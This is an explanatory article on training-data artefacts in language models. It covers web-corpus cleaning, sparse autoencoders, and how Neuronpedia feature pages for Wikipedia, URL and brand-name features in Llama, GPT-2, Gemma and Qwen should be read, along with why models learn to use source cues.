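# Training-data artefacts in model features: what features for "Wikipedia", URLs and brand names reveal

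## From web pages to features: the background

Language models learn to write by predicting text, most of which comes from the web. Inside a trained model, researchers can identify *features*, which are directions in the model's internal activations that respond to a describable property of the input. Many features respond to the subject of a text, while others respond to signs of its origin, such as a website's name, a fragment of a web address, a brand or a line of page boilerplate. Features that respond to origin are *training-data artefacts*. They reflect how people published, collected or formatted the training data more than its content, but they aren't necessarily errors.

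Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues the features of open models, lists a feature in Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open model with eight billion parameters, that is labelled as occurrences of the word "Wikipedia" and its related URL patterns. When active, the feature also makes the model more likely to continue with "/wiki". The word "Wikipedia" and links to the site appear on a great many pages that other people wrote and host, so the feature does not establish that Meta trained Llama on Wikipedia, that the model has Wikipedia's articles stored somewhere, or that it relies on Wikipedia when it answers, though all of that may be true.

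### From page to activation

Most large open corpora begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots collected since 2008. The archive provides each page as raw HTML, in WARC format, and as plain text, in WET format. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which documents a large public corpus, reports that the WET files keep too much boilerplate and menu text. FineWeb therefore uses text extracted directly from the HTML.

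Extracting the main content of a web page is difficult because HTML describes how a page should look, as *AICC* (2025) points out, and pages surround their main content with menus, advertisements, sidebars and footers. The usual tools rely on rules of thumb. jusText splits a page into blocks and keeps or drops each one according to its length, link density and share of very common words. Another tool, resiliparse, uses HTML tags and text patterns, which makes it fast. *ReScraper* (2026), a recent cleaning system, lists many things an extractor should remove, including breadcrumbs, share buttons, cookie banners, login boxes, comment forms and "related posts". Many of these are *source cues*, meaning anything in the input that points to its origin.

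The next steps vary between developers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes them for the model with the Wikipedia feature. Meta's engineers wrote their own HTML parser, kept only the latest copy of the page at each web address and removed near-duplicate documents. They then deleted lines that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. This last rule removed leftover navigation menus and cookie warnings. It also removed a good deal of frequent, well-written text, but the engineers kept the rule because the resulting models did better. They also experimented with quality classifiers, including one that predicts whether Wikipedia would be likely to reference a given text. The pages Wikipedia cites can therefore influence what enters a corpus, even if the corpus contains no text from Wikipedia itself.

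A tokeniser turns the remaining text into *tokens*, the units a language model reads. A token may be a word, part of a word or a string such as "/wiki". A few tokens hardly ever occur in the training text, and models handle these *glitch tokens* badly. The model reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one, and training adjusts its parameters to favour the token that came next in the text. Meta repeated this over about 15 trillion tokens. Training treats an article and its footer alike, so the model also has to predict any copyright line that survives the cleaning.

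At every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called *activations*. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and the list passed from one layer to the next, called the residual stream, has 4,096 entries. Later layers can use information about the text so far, including any sign of its source, only if those numbers contain it.

The most obvious cue to a page's source, its address, usually doesn't reach the model. Common Crawl records the address, and many corpora store it beside the text, but standard training presents only the document. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) observe this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* and propose putting the address back. A model trained in the standard way learns what web addresses look like from those that people typed into their pages, for example in a reference list or a forum post, so a feature for "wikipedia.org"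 is primarily a feature for *mentions* of Wikipedia.

### What survives the cleaning

Quite a lot of boilerplate survives text extraction. *UnifiedCrawl* (2024) reports that copyright notices, headers and footers remained after processing with trafilatura, a popular text extractor, and that removing them took a separate pass for repeated passages. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, counted repeated strings in ten corpora. In C4, a cleaned-up snapshot of Common Crawl from April 2019, one of the most common ten-token sequences contains "You can follow any responses to this entry through", a stock line from blogs. In OSCAR, another corpus built on Common Crawl, 1.8 million documents consist of the same notice telling visitors to register before they log in.

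*FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o mini to label each of 328,472 lines from 20,000 FineWeb documents, all of which had already passed FineWeb's own filters. About 14 percent of the lines were labelled low quality. References and citations made up 2.7 percent of all lines, promotional text and spam 2.2 percent, contact details 1.2 percent, navigation 1.0 percent, technical metadata 1.0 percent and legal notices 0.9 percent. The lines with the worst scores include a bank's copyright footer containing the bank's name, the photo tags of a picture from Anglesey, and a line giving a patent's publication number.

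Without the promotional lines, the other five categories come to nearly 7 percent, or about one line in fifteen. That is only a rough guide to how many source cues remain. The labels come from a language model, though two human annotators agreed with them reasonably well (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). The more serious problem is that Henriksson and colleagues set out to measure quality, not origin. A well-formed sentence that begins "According to Wikipedia" counts as clean, but it is as good a source cue as any footer.

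Which cues survive also depends on the corpus. C4 excludes every line that does not end in a punctuation mark, which removes most menus and bare headings. It also omits the markers "[1]" and "[citation needed]", which are among the most typical features of a Wikipedia page. Henriksson and colleagues compared C4 with two other corpora, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, and found no such character-level filter in either. A model trained only on C4 would therefore be exposed to far fewer of these markers than one trained on FineWeb.

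The choice of extractor also changes which pages survive filtering. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran the same filtering pipeline on the output of resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText. Of all the pages that survived, only 39 percent survived under more than one extractor. The differences depend to some extent on the website. For about a quarter of the web domains with at least 50 pages, 60 percent or more of the surviving pages came from a single extractor. Two developers who start from the same crawl but use different extractors could therefore end up with noticeably different collections of websites.

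### How the text is spread over sites

A few developers have published their corpora, which give some idea of what a model's training data is likely to contain. C4 holds about 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) were surprised to find, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, that C4's largest source by tokens is patents.google.com. Wikipedia and news sites are also well represented. No site dominates, since even the New York Times, which supplies the most pages according to Elazar and colleagues, accounts for under 0.05 percent of the total.

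Smaller domains also vary widely in size. Elazar and colleagues count about 15.7 million web domains in C4. The median domain contributes 964 tokens, perhaps a page or two of text, while the domain at the 99th percentile contributes 137,117. A small number of big sites raise the average to nearly 9,800 tokens, ten times the median. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarly uneven distribution in a more recent 200-billion-token subset of Common Crawl, where 18,500 domains have more than a thousand documents each and 14.7 million have fewer. A model has thousands of chances to learn the patterns of a site in the first group but only one or two for most of the rest, so it would be odd to expect a dedicated feature for any of them.

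Other corpora look quite different. The Pile, which has about 286 billion tokens, combines 22 sources chosen in advance and repeats those judged best, so Wikipedia's text appears three times. In *DataComp-LM*, by contrast, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) released a pool of 240 trillion tokens from 200 billion documents, all of Common Crawl before 2023, and filtered it down to a training set of 3.8 trillion tokens. Image collections can be even more lopsided. In LAION-2B-en, which has 2.3 billion captioned images, a single server belonging to the shopping platform Shopify accounts for almost 6 percent of the entries.

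No such inventory exists for Llama 3. Meta gives the mix by type (roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent non-English text) but does not list the sites. This is normal, even for models whose weights anyone can download, and it is one reason features that respond to source names attract attention. They seem to show what is in an undisclosed corpus.

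### Features as directions

Searching for a "Wikipedia detector" among single neurons, the individual entries in a model's lists of activations, mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study by the AI company Anthropic, examined a very small language model trained on The Pile, with one layer and 512 neurons in the part under study. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Citations and HTTP requests are marks of a text's format or origin, but the neuron's activity alone could not distinguish them from English dialogue.

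The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at exact right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are active at a time. Features for source cues usually meet this condition, because a single passage rarely combines, for example, a patent, a Korean news story and a server log.

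Bricken and colleagues came to think that superposition does not fully explain why neurons have mixed meanings, and they illustrate this with a small calculation. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and the text contains four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.7. Training to predict text can therefore produce neurons with mixed meanings, and building a model without superposition would not get rid of them.

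The alternative is to leave the model as it is and look for better directions afterwards. Write **x** for the vector of activations at one token. The aim is to express it as a sum of a few features:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, a vector of length one; fᵢ(x) is a number that gives how strongly the feature is active at this token; and b is a constant offset. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns such a decomposition from examples. Its first half, the encoder, computes the strengths:

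fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)ᵢ

Wₑ is a matrix of learned weights, b_d and bₑ are learned offsets, and the function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so that a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by its direction and adds up the results (together with the offset b, which in this design is the same vector as b_d) to give a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

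L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, weighted by the constant λ.

The penalty is what leads the autoencoder to represent different patterns with separate features. A sparse autoencoder normally has many more features than the activations have dimensions, so it could rebuild any given vector in many ways, and the penalty favours those that use few features. If citations and Korean text almost never occur together, giving each its own direction incurs a smaller penalty than rebuilding both from several mixed directions. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors. The full set of features that one autoencoder learns is called its *dictionary*, and theirs ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. One of these features responds to Arabic script,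 while the single neuron that tracks it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

The Llama feature comes from a later variant of the method. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 sparse autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B, covering every layer. They dropped the penalty term and enforced sparsity directly. During training, only the K most active features contribute to each reconstruction; afterwards, a fixed threshold keeps about K features active on average. The Wikipedia feature is one of 32,768 in the dictionary for the residual stream at layer 18. The researchers collected the activations by running Llama on text from SlimPajama, a public corpus. They did not have Meta's training data, so the dictionary reflects what Llama does with SlimPajama.

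### Probes, ablation and steering

An autoencoder is trained only on activations, so its features could in principle capture patterns in the text that play no part in how the model works, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers have three common tools for checking whether a feature does play a part.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to test whether they contain particular information, such as whether a passage comes from Wikipedia. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

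*Ablation* means removing a feature from the activations by setting its strength to zero, then running the rest of the model as usual. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text.

*Steering* increases a feature's activation instead. The same researchers gave their model the numbers from one to ten, fixed the Arabic feature at its highest observed value and sampled continuations. They did this to check that the output changed as they expected from their interpretation of the feature.

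### Four claims to keep apart

The conclusions that a reader might draw from the Wikipedia feature call for different evidence, and each can be true while others are false.

The weakest claim is that the model recognises the source's name. Supporting it requires only a feature that responds to "Wikipedia" and little else, and some evidence that the model uses that feature. The model could have learned such a feature entirely from mentions of Wikipedia on other websites.

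A stronger claim is that the developer trained the model on the source. The straightforward way to settle this is to search the training corpus, which is possible for C4. Dodge and colleagues found 53.6 percent of the sentences in QNLI, a question-answering test built from Wikipedia, word for word in C4. Those sentences may not have come from Wikipedia directly, since other sites copy it freely. Nobody outside Meta can run the same search on Llama's training data.

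A further claim is that the model has memorised text from the source, which can be tested by checking whether it can reproduce passages verbatim. A model can be trained on a page without memorising it. A memorised passage also does not prove that the developer collected the original site, for the same reason that the QNLI sentences do not.

The last claim is that the model relies on the source when it answers. Testing this requires changing something and watching the output. Gao and colleagues put "en.wikipedia.org" in front of the text a model was to continue, and the continuations became less toxic, even for a model trained in the standard way, without addresses. For models that had seen addresses during training, an address they had made up, factquizmaster.com, improved answers to common-knowledge questions. That site does not exist, so the models cannot have been trained on its contents.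 A model can therefore respond to the *name* of a source without drawing on anything the source published.

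## What Wikipedia, URL and brand-name features look like

A feature's page on Neuronpedia has a short label, some example passages and a few numbers. People tend to quote the label, but it is weak evidence on its own. The passages and numbers can support it, though they don't for several source features.

### How to read a feature page

Each page begins with an identifier. The Wikipedia feature in Llama 3.1 8B is number 25532 in the dictionary "18-llamascope-res-32k", whose name stands for layer 18, Llama Scope, residual stream and about 32,000 features. The number identifies the feature only within that dictionary.

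According to Neuronpedia's guide *SAE Features*, a language model writes a feature's label after seeing the text on which the feature is most active. GPT-4o mini wrote the label for feature 25532. It used the site's older labelling method, which relies on the activating text and leaves out the tokens that the feature makes more likely (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). This makes the label less complete, but it also makes the list of likelier tokens independent evidence, because GPT-4o mini could not have copied the label from that list.

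Readers can compare the label with the top-activating examples, the passages where the feature reached its highest values. *Announcing Neuronpedia*, a post by the site's creators, warns that these examples can mislead. The site therefore also lets visitors enter their own text and see where the feature activates.

*Activation density* is the share of tokens on which a feature is active. For feature 25532 it is 0.008 percent, or one token in 12,500. According to Neuronpedia, the page is based on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, all from SlimPajama, for a total of 3,145,728 tokens. If the site measured the density on these prompts, the feature was active on about 252 tokens (between 236 and 267, because the site rounds densities to three decimal places). Even if each of those tokens came from a different prompt, about 99 percent of the prompts did not activate the feature.

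Such rarity is normal. Joseph Bloom, who trained a set of dictionaries for OpenAI's GPT-2 small, writes in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* that most features in a good dictionary are active on between one token in 100,000 and one in 1,000. Features active on more than one token in 100 are generally hard to interpret.

The page also lists the ten tokens that the feature raises most and the ten that it lowers most. This is the feature's *output effect*, and *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* describes the calculation. A language model ends with a matrix that holds one vector, u_v, for every token *v* in its vocabulary. Multiplying that vector by the feature's direction d gives the effect on the token:

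w_v = u_v · d

A feature active with strength f adds f × w_v to the token's score, or *logit*, from which the model computes the token's probability. Adding z to a score multiplies the token's odds against any unaffected token by e^z. For "/wiki", w is 0.20, so at a strength of 5 (an illustrative value) the odds rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. This approximation leaves out both the feature's effects through later layers and the rescaling that the model applies to its activations just before the output.

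Any direction, even a meaningless one, has ten tokens that it raises most. Neuronpedia has a page for a feature in Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba, with a density of 0.000 percent and no known activations. Its most-raised tokens are "olf" at 0.30 and "unfinished" at 0.27, and its most-lowered tokens are at −0.27. A value of 0.20 is therefore not impressive in itself. Values from different models are also not on the same scale, so it matters more whether the raised tokens are related.

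The list for feature 25532 includes several tokens that fit with Wikipedia, such as "/wiki", " entry", " enc", "/commons", " Commons" and "pedia". A space at the start means that the token begins a new word. In the address of a Wikipedia article, "/wiki" comes straight after "wikipedia.org". In a sentence, " entry" can naturally follow "Wikipedia". Wikimedia Commons is the media library that Wikipedia's parent foundation runs, and " enc" may be the start of "encyclopedia".

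The output effect thus supports both parts of the label, the word and the URL pattern. The connection to Commons also suggests that the feature involves more than a string of letters. "Wikipedia" is not in the top ten, and the feature mostly favours what comes *after* a mention of the site. The lowered tokens, such as " Meadow" and "807", have no obvious connection to Wikipedia, but lowered tokens often make no sense even for features that are otherwise easy to interpret.

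### A brand-name label with little support

Neuronpedia describes feature 1562, at layer 15 of the same model, as "specific brand names and web URLs associated with products or services". It comes from a larger dictionary of about 131,000 features. Its density is 0.019 percent, so over the same number of prompts it would be active on about 598 tokens, more than twice as many as the Wikipedia feature. Going by label and density alone, it looks like an equally good example of a training-data artefact.

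Its output effect is almost flat, however. The raised tokens include ".org" and ".com", both at 0.07, but " Zak", " priv" and ".son" have the same value, and the most-lowered tokens, such as " defense" and "ripe", are at −0.06. Because the feature raises ".com" and " Zak" by practically the same amount, its direct effect barely changes the odds between them, however active it is. Two domain endings among ten tokens are probably not a coincidence in a vocabulary of about 128,000, so the "web URLs" half of the label has a little support, but the list contains no brand names.

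The label could still be right. Layer 15 is about halfway through the model, and the feature may affect the output through later layers, which the calculation ignores. *Query Lens*, a method from 2026, accounts for some of these indirect effects and also looks for the inputs that activate a feature. It finds coherent sets of tokens for features that the ordinary method leaves unreadable. Feature 1562 could be one of them, but for now its label is little more than GPT-4o mini's guess from the examples that activate it most strongly.

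### Features for a word or string

Features that respond to signs of where a text came from could be of three kinds. Some may respond to a particular word or string, such as "Wikipedia". Others may respond to a format, such as a web address, markup or boilerplate. A third kind may respond to a type of source across a whole passage, such as encyclopaedic prose, even if the passage never mentions an encyclopaedia.

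Most features with "Wikipedia" or "Wiki" in their labels seem to be of the word-or-string kind. Here are ten of them, from five models:

| Model and layer | Neuronpedia page | Density | Most-raised tokens | Largest rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 0 | feature 2923 | 0.020% | " Wikipedia", "Wikipedia", " wik" | 3.87, −0.69 |
| GPT-2 small, 2 | feature 8795 | 0.007% | "ipedia", " Wikipedia", "Wikipedia" | 1.44, −0.73 |
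| GPT-2 small, 4 | feature 6751 | 0.011% | "wiki", "Leaks", "hack" | 0.97, −0.72 |
| GPT-2 small, 9 | feature 25 | 0.068% | "org", "wiki", "psons" | 0.93, −0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 1 | feature 6669 | 0.458% | " Wikipedia", then unrelated fragments | 0.61, −0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 5 | feature 4694 | 0.093% | "wikipedia", " Wikipedia", "Wikipedia" | 2.56, −0.76 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | feature 164 | 0.230% | "wiki", "wikipedia", " wiki" | 1.36, −0.94 |
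| Llama 3.1 8B, 18 | feature 25532 | 0.008% | "/wiki", " entry", " enc" | 0.20, −0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, 25 | feature 14445 | 0.025% | " Wikipedia", " Wiki", " wiki" | 0.37, −0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, 23 | feature 162496 | 0.010% | "arith", "existing", "existent" | 0.28, −0.26 |

GPT-2's layer 0 feature is strictly a word feature, because it cannot depend on neighbouring words. The dictionary for that layer takes the activations before the first layer, when they contain only the token's own input vector and its position. The feature's output effect of 3.87 for " Wikipedia" is large mostly because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end. A direction close to the input vector for " Wikipedia" therefore automatically gives " Wikipedia" a high score, which doesn't imply that the model predicts the word twice in a row.

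By layer 2 the most-raised token is "ipedia", which completes "Wik". Neuronpedia also lists " encyclopedia", " Commons" and "ileaks", which would turn "Wik" into "Wikileaks". The feature therefore seems to be partly about the first three letters, although both of its labels mention only Wikipedia. At layer 4, "Leaks" is raised almost as much as "wiki", and one of the two Neuronpedia labels describes the feature only as references to "Wiki" and "wiki". WikiLeaks and Wikipedia share only the start of their names, so a feature that covers both has picked up that string rather than a source.

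*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, by Lerner, Balcells and colleagues, found that many features pass from one layer to the next and that some become more specialised in later layers. But researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each layer, so a shared label isn't enough to show that these GPT-2 features are one feature at successive stages. OpenAI left Wikipedia's own pages out of GPT-2's training corpus, so the model learned these features from other sites.

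The feature in Llama 3 8B Instruct, a version of Llama 3 that Meta tuned for conversation, has the more specific label "references to Wikipedia accounts and their contributions". Its raised tokens are spellings of "Wikipedia" and "wiki", plus " article" at 0.30. None of them concerns accounts, users or edits. The label may still describe the activating text correctly, since a discussion of Wikipedia's editors would often repeat the site's name, but the raised tokens support only the broader claim that the feature has to do with Wikipedia. Neuronpedia doesn't give a number of prompts for this feature, so its density can't be converted into a count.

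The layer 5 feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, is similar. Neuronpedia labels it "references to Wikipedia URLs", but the tokens it raises are different spellings of the site's name, including the French "Wikipédia", and do not include "http", "org" or "/wiki". Gemma 2 also uses the same matrix for input and output, so part of this may be an echo of the input, as in GPT-2.

The layer 1 feature raises Wikipedia's name in English, French and Ukrainian, along with tokens that have no apparent link to it. Its largest decrease is bigger than its largest increase. The token "IntoConstraints", a fragment of program code, is among the most lowered for all three Gemma features, so its presence probably reflects some quirk of the vocabulary and has little to do with Wikipedia.

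For Qwen3-4B, the label is the only evidence that the feature is related to Wikipedia. The feature comes from a set of *transcoders* that Hanna and Piotrowski released in August 2025, according to Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-4B*. Transcoders are relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict the output of one part of a layer from its input. The label is ".wikipedia", but the tokens the feature raises are no more coherent than those of the Qwen feature that was never active, and the values are about the same size. The feature may well respond to ".wikipedia" in the input, but its direct effect on the output is no evidence that it does.

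### Features for a format

URL features are the clearest examples of the format kind. Feature 8228 at layer 7 of GPT-2 small has the label "URLs or web links" and a density of 0.013 percent. The token it raises most, at 1.90, is "://", which normally follows "http" or "https". Neuronpedia also lists "www", "docs", "books" and "youtu", the beginning of YouTube's short address, all of which could begin a site's name. It also lists "natureconservancy", an environmental charity's name as it appears in a web address. The label closely matches the output effect, and the match is informative because the label came from the older labelling method.

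Other models have similar features. Neuronpedia lists one at layer 3 of Gemma 2 9B that raises "http" by 2.33 and "https" by 1.82, and also raises "mailto", the prefix of an email link in HTML. It also lists a layer 12 feature in Gemma 2 2B that raises "com", "gov", "org" and "™", the sign that usually follows a brand or product name.

A single feature can combine a word and a format. Feature 25 at layer 9 of GPT-2 small, which Neuronpedia labels "URLs related to Wikipedia", raises "org" and "wiki" about equally. Its density is nearly ten times that of the layer 2 Wikipedia feature. This may be partly because a web address takes up several tokens, so a feature that stays active through the whole address fires several times per link, while a feature for the name fires once or twice.

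A second URL feature at the same layer, number 280, is harder to explain. Neuronpedia gives it two labels about URLs and a density of 0.114 percent, almost nine times that of the URL feature at layer 7. But the tokens it raises are mostly the ends of ordinary words, such as "usterity", "uthor", "cean" and "velength". They would make sense after a stray letter or two, completing "austerity", "author", "ocean" and "wavelength". The feature may respond to the random-looking characters in many links, which would fit the "alphanumeric patterns" in one of its labels, or the labels may be wrong. The output effect alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

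Sometimes the tokens a feature lowers are more useful for understanding it than the tokens it raises. A feature in Gemma 2 27B, which according to Neuronpedia responds to parts of web addresses, lowers " and" by 1.30, the comma by 1.26 and "www" by 1.02. None of these is likely in the middle of an address, where any "www" has already appeared.

Models also have features for formats other than web addresses. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) mentions two that Bricken and colleagues found, one for DNA sequences and one for base64, a way of writing computer files as long strings of letters and digits.

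Lin describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that appeared to respond to a format but turned out to be narrower. In every top example, the next token was "8", so Lin's newer method labels the feature "say 8". With the older method, even the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled it "citation numbers", which would suggest that it responds to reference lists.

### URL features in Gemma 3

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, released in December 2025, is a set of interpretability tools that includes feature dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models. One feature at layer 31 of the 27-billion-parameter chat model is labelled "urls and domain names" and is active on 0.313 percent of tokens. It most strongly promotes the token "www" (0.47), followed by fragments such as "op" and "az". Neuronpedia measured the feature's density on chatbot conversations rather than web pages, so it isn't comparable with the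 densities of the older URL features.

The match between "www" and the label is also weaker evidence than it would have been in GPT-2. According to Neuronpedia, the newer labelling method gives the labelling model the ten tokens the feature raises most, along with 24 tokens of text around each peak. The label may therefore partly reflect the output effect that seems to confirm it.

For the base version of the same model, Neuronpedia lists a layer 16 feature with two labels, each written by a different language model. Both labels are about web addresses, and one mentions "www". The feature was active on 0.001 percent of about 100 million tokens, or roughly 1,000. The tokens it makes more likely include a carriage return, " a", " for" and " during". If it responded mainly to "www", one might expect it to make a full stop more likely. Both labels come from the same method, which does not consider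 the feature's effect on output, so their agreement is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems.

Another label tentatively connects a feature in the chat model with URLs and academic resources because of words like "org" and "Portal". However, the labelling model's output on Neuronpedia also describes the raised tokens as mostly in non-English scripts.

### Features for a kind of source

None of these examples clearly shows the third kind of feature, which responds to a type of source across a whole passage. To show that a model has such a feature for Wikipedia, a researcher would need to find one that stays active on ordinary words throughout encyclopaedic text, including text that names no website and contains no links.

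The best candidate among the Wikipedia features is at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, labelled "references to Wikipedia and its articles". It is active on 0.230 percent of tokens, or about one in 435, which is about 29 times the density of the Llama feature. That seems too often for a feature that responds only to the word "Wikipedia". Neuronpedia used 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens for the feature's page, so the feature would be active on about 10,850 tokens. The density would be the same whether these were all the tokens in about 85 prompts of encyclopaedic text or single tokens in 10,850 different prompts.

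A high density can also have more ordinary explanations. The dictionary's name indicates that about 82 of its 16,384 features are active on an average token, so the average feature has a density of 0.5 percent, and this one is below average. The layer 1 feature in the same model is active twice as often, but it is probably too early in the network to represent something as abstract as a writing style. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* reports that neurons in early layers mostly respond to short sequences of tokens, and that broader concepts appear in the middle layers.

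A Gemma 3 feature labelled "documentation links and related topics" raises the model's scores for "Introduction", "Installation", "Using", "Concepts" and the Chinese word for "concepts", and lowers them for "documentation" and "official". The raised words are typical headings in software manuals, and the Chinese token suggests that the feature is not tied to one English string. The feature more likely responds to documentation links than to manuals as a whole, and helps predict the titles that follow the links. Neuronpedia gives its density as 0.006 percent, which would be very low for a feature that was active throughout every manual.

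Searching by label may also be a poor way to find passage-level features. Neuronpedia holds more than 50 million features, and searching their labels for "Wikipedia" favours labels close in meaning to that word. A feature might be active throughout encyclopaedic prose, but a language model given only the activating passages might well label it "biographical details" or "formal descriptions of places", and the search could easily miss it.

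## Why models learn to use source names and URLs

Training changes a language model to make it better at predicting the next token. If recognising a source helps with that often enough, the model will tend to learn to recognise it, whether or not its developers intended this. In simple cases, the benefit can be calculated.

### What a source cue is worth

When a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −log₂ p, measured in bits. Consider the line "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia", which appears under the titles of Wikipedia's articles. Suppose that a model gives "encyclopedia" a probability of 0.001 if it ignores the word "Wikipedia" and 0.98 if it uses it. (These numbers are invented, and they treat "encyclopedia" as one token.) The saving is

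log₂(0.98 ÷ 0.001) ≈ 9.9 bits

That is almost all of the loss, which falls from about 10 bits to 0.03. But if the line occurs only once in ten million tokens, the average reduction is about a millionth of a bit per token. The model can also achieve this by learning the phrase, without learning what Wikipedia is. Likewise, the Llama feature that makes "/wiki" more likely would be useful even if it responded only to a fixed string.

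Recognising a source is more useful when it helps with a whole document. According to Gao and colleagues, the five most common sites in DCLM-Baseline, the filtered corpus from DataComp-LM, are Wikipedia, Stack Overflow, the Guardian, Urban Dictionary and FanFiction.net. They differ in topic, vocabulary, layout and reliability. If recognising a Wikipedia article saves 0.05 bits on each token, it saves 50 bits over an article of 1,000 tokens, five times the saving on the word "encyclopedia". If Wikipedia also supplies one token in every thousand, the average saving across the corpus is about 50 times that from the phrase.

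A model trained in the standard way has to work out the source from the text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe the ideal solution for a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit:

P(next token | text) = Σₛ P(next token | text, s) × P(s | text)

The probability of the next token is a sum over possible sources, in which the token's probability in each source is multiplied by the probability of that source given the text so far. Suppose Reddit and Wikipedia are the only possible sources and are equally likely at first, and the text then includes a phrase that is nine times as common on Reddit. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Reddit rises to 90 percent. If "sucks" has a 0.02 chance of coming next on Reddit and a 0.0001 chance on Wikipedia, its overall probability rises from 0.010 to 0.018. A few Reddit-like sentences could therefore put a model into what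 Castillo and colleagues call a "Reddit mode". A site's footer or part of its address can shift the odds much faster than style does. The site's name alone is weaker evidence, since people on Reddit write "Wikipedia" too.

The equation describes what a model should output, and a real model may come close to that without a separate feature for the source. The equation also shows that an ideal predictor would gain little from a source label. Without the label, such a predictor gives each document at least P(s) times the probability it would give with the label. The label therefore reduces its total loss on a document by at most −log₂ P(s) bits, however long the document is. This limit is one bit for two equally common sources, and averages less than 24 bits per document for the 15.7 million web domains in C4. Most of the benefit comes from using information about the source, which a model can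 infer from the text. Real models are far from ideal, though, and a label could still help them by making the patterns easier to learn.

### Facts that come up again

A source can also indicate which facts are worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this with short biographies of invented people. A program wrote each biography by picking a sentence template for each of six facts: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. Because the facts were random, Allen-Zhu and Li could calculate how many bits of them a model had stored. GPT-2-style models trained only on biographies stored about two bits per parameter when they saw each person 1,000 times, in varying words, and about one bit per parameter with 100 exposures.

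In the next experiment, useful biographies made up only one-eighth of the training tokens. The rest came from junk biographies of 100 million other people, written in the same format. In the examples that Allen-Zhu and Li give, each of these people appeared 0.2 times or less on average, so the model had practically no chance to learn about them. Training ran eight times as long, so that each useful biography still had 100 exposures. In some versions, a special marker token came before every useful biography.

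| Junk in the other seven-eighths | Marker on useful texts | Exposures | Capacity for useful facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No junk | No | 100 | Baseline |
| 100 million people | No | 100 | Up to 20 times lower |
| 100 million people | No | 300 | 3 times lower |
| 100 million people | No | 600 | 1.5 times lower |
| 100 million people | No | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
| 100 million people | Yes | 100 | 2 times lower |
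| 100 million people | Yes | 300 | Same as baseline |
| 1,000 people | No | 100 | Same as baseline |

With the marker, three times as many exposures were enough to make up for the junk, but without it even ten times as many were not quite enough. The run with ten times as many exposures took 80 times as long as the baseline.

The last row shows that junk did no harm when it consisted of the same 1,000 people over and over. The damage came from facts that hardly ever returned, not from the amount of junk in itself. The model can't tell a useful biography from a junk one until it recognises the name, so early in training it has no hint as to which facts will come back. The marker provides that hint, and Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to writing "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph.

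Nobody told the model that the marked texts were the good ones, and it could learn this only because their facts kept recurring. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, marking the junk instead also works, although they consider this impractical on the web, where junk comes from a great many sites. The marker helps because it lets the model tell the two groups apart, whichever group carries it.

These experiments demonstrate a mechanism, but its effect is probably smaller on real data. The marker was the only cue that separated useful text from junk, whereas a Wikipedia article differs from spam in many ways besides its address. There were only two sources, and the marker was always accurate. "Useful" also just meant "repeated", and many false claims are repeated on the web. The training text contained no real web pages or addresses, so "wikipedia.org" is only an analogy.

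### Training with the address in view

*Metadata conditioning* means training a model with information about each document, such as its URL, placed before the text. Researchers have tried it on real web pages in several studies, which provide evidence about whether source information is useful to a model and how the model uses it. But because the researchers added the source labels on purpose and didn't identify any individual feature, these studies can't establish how a particular feature, such as the Wikipedia feature in Llama, came about.

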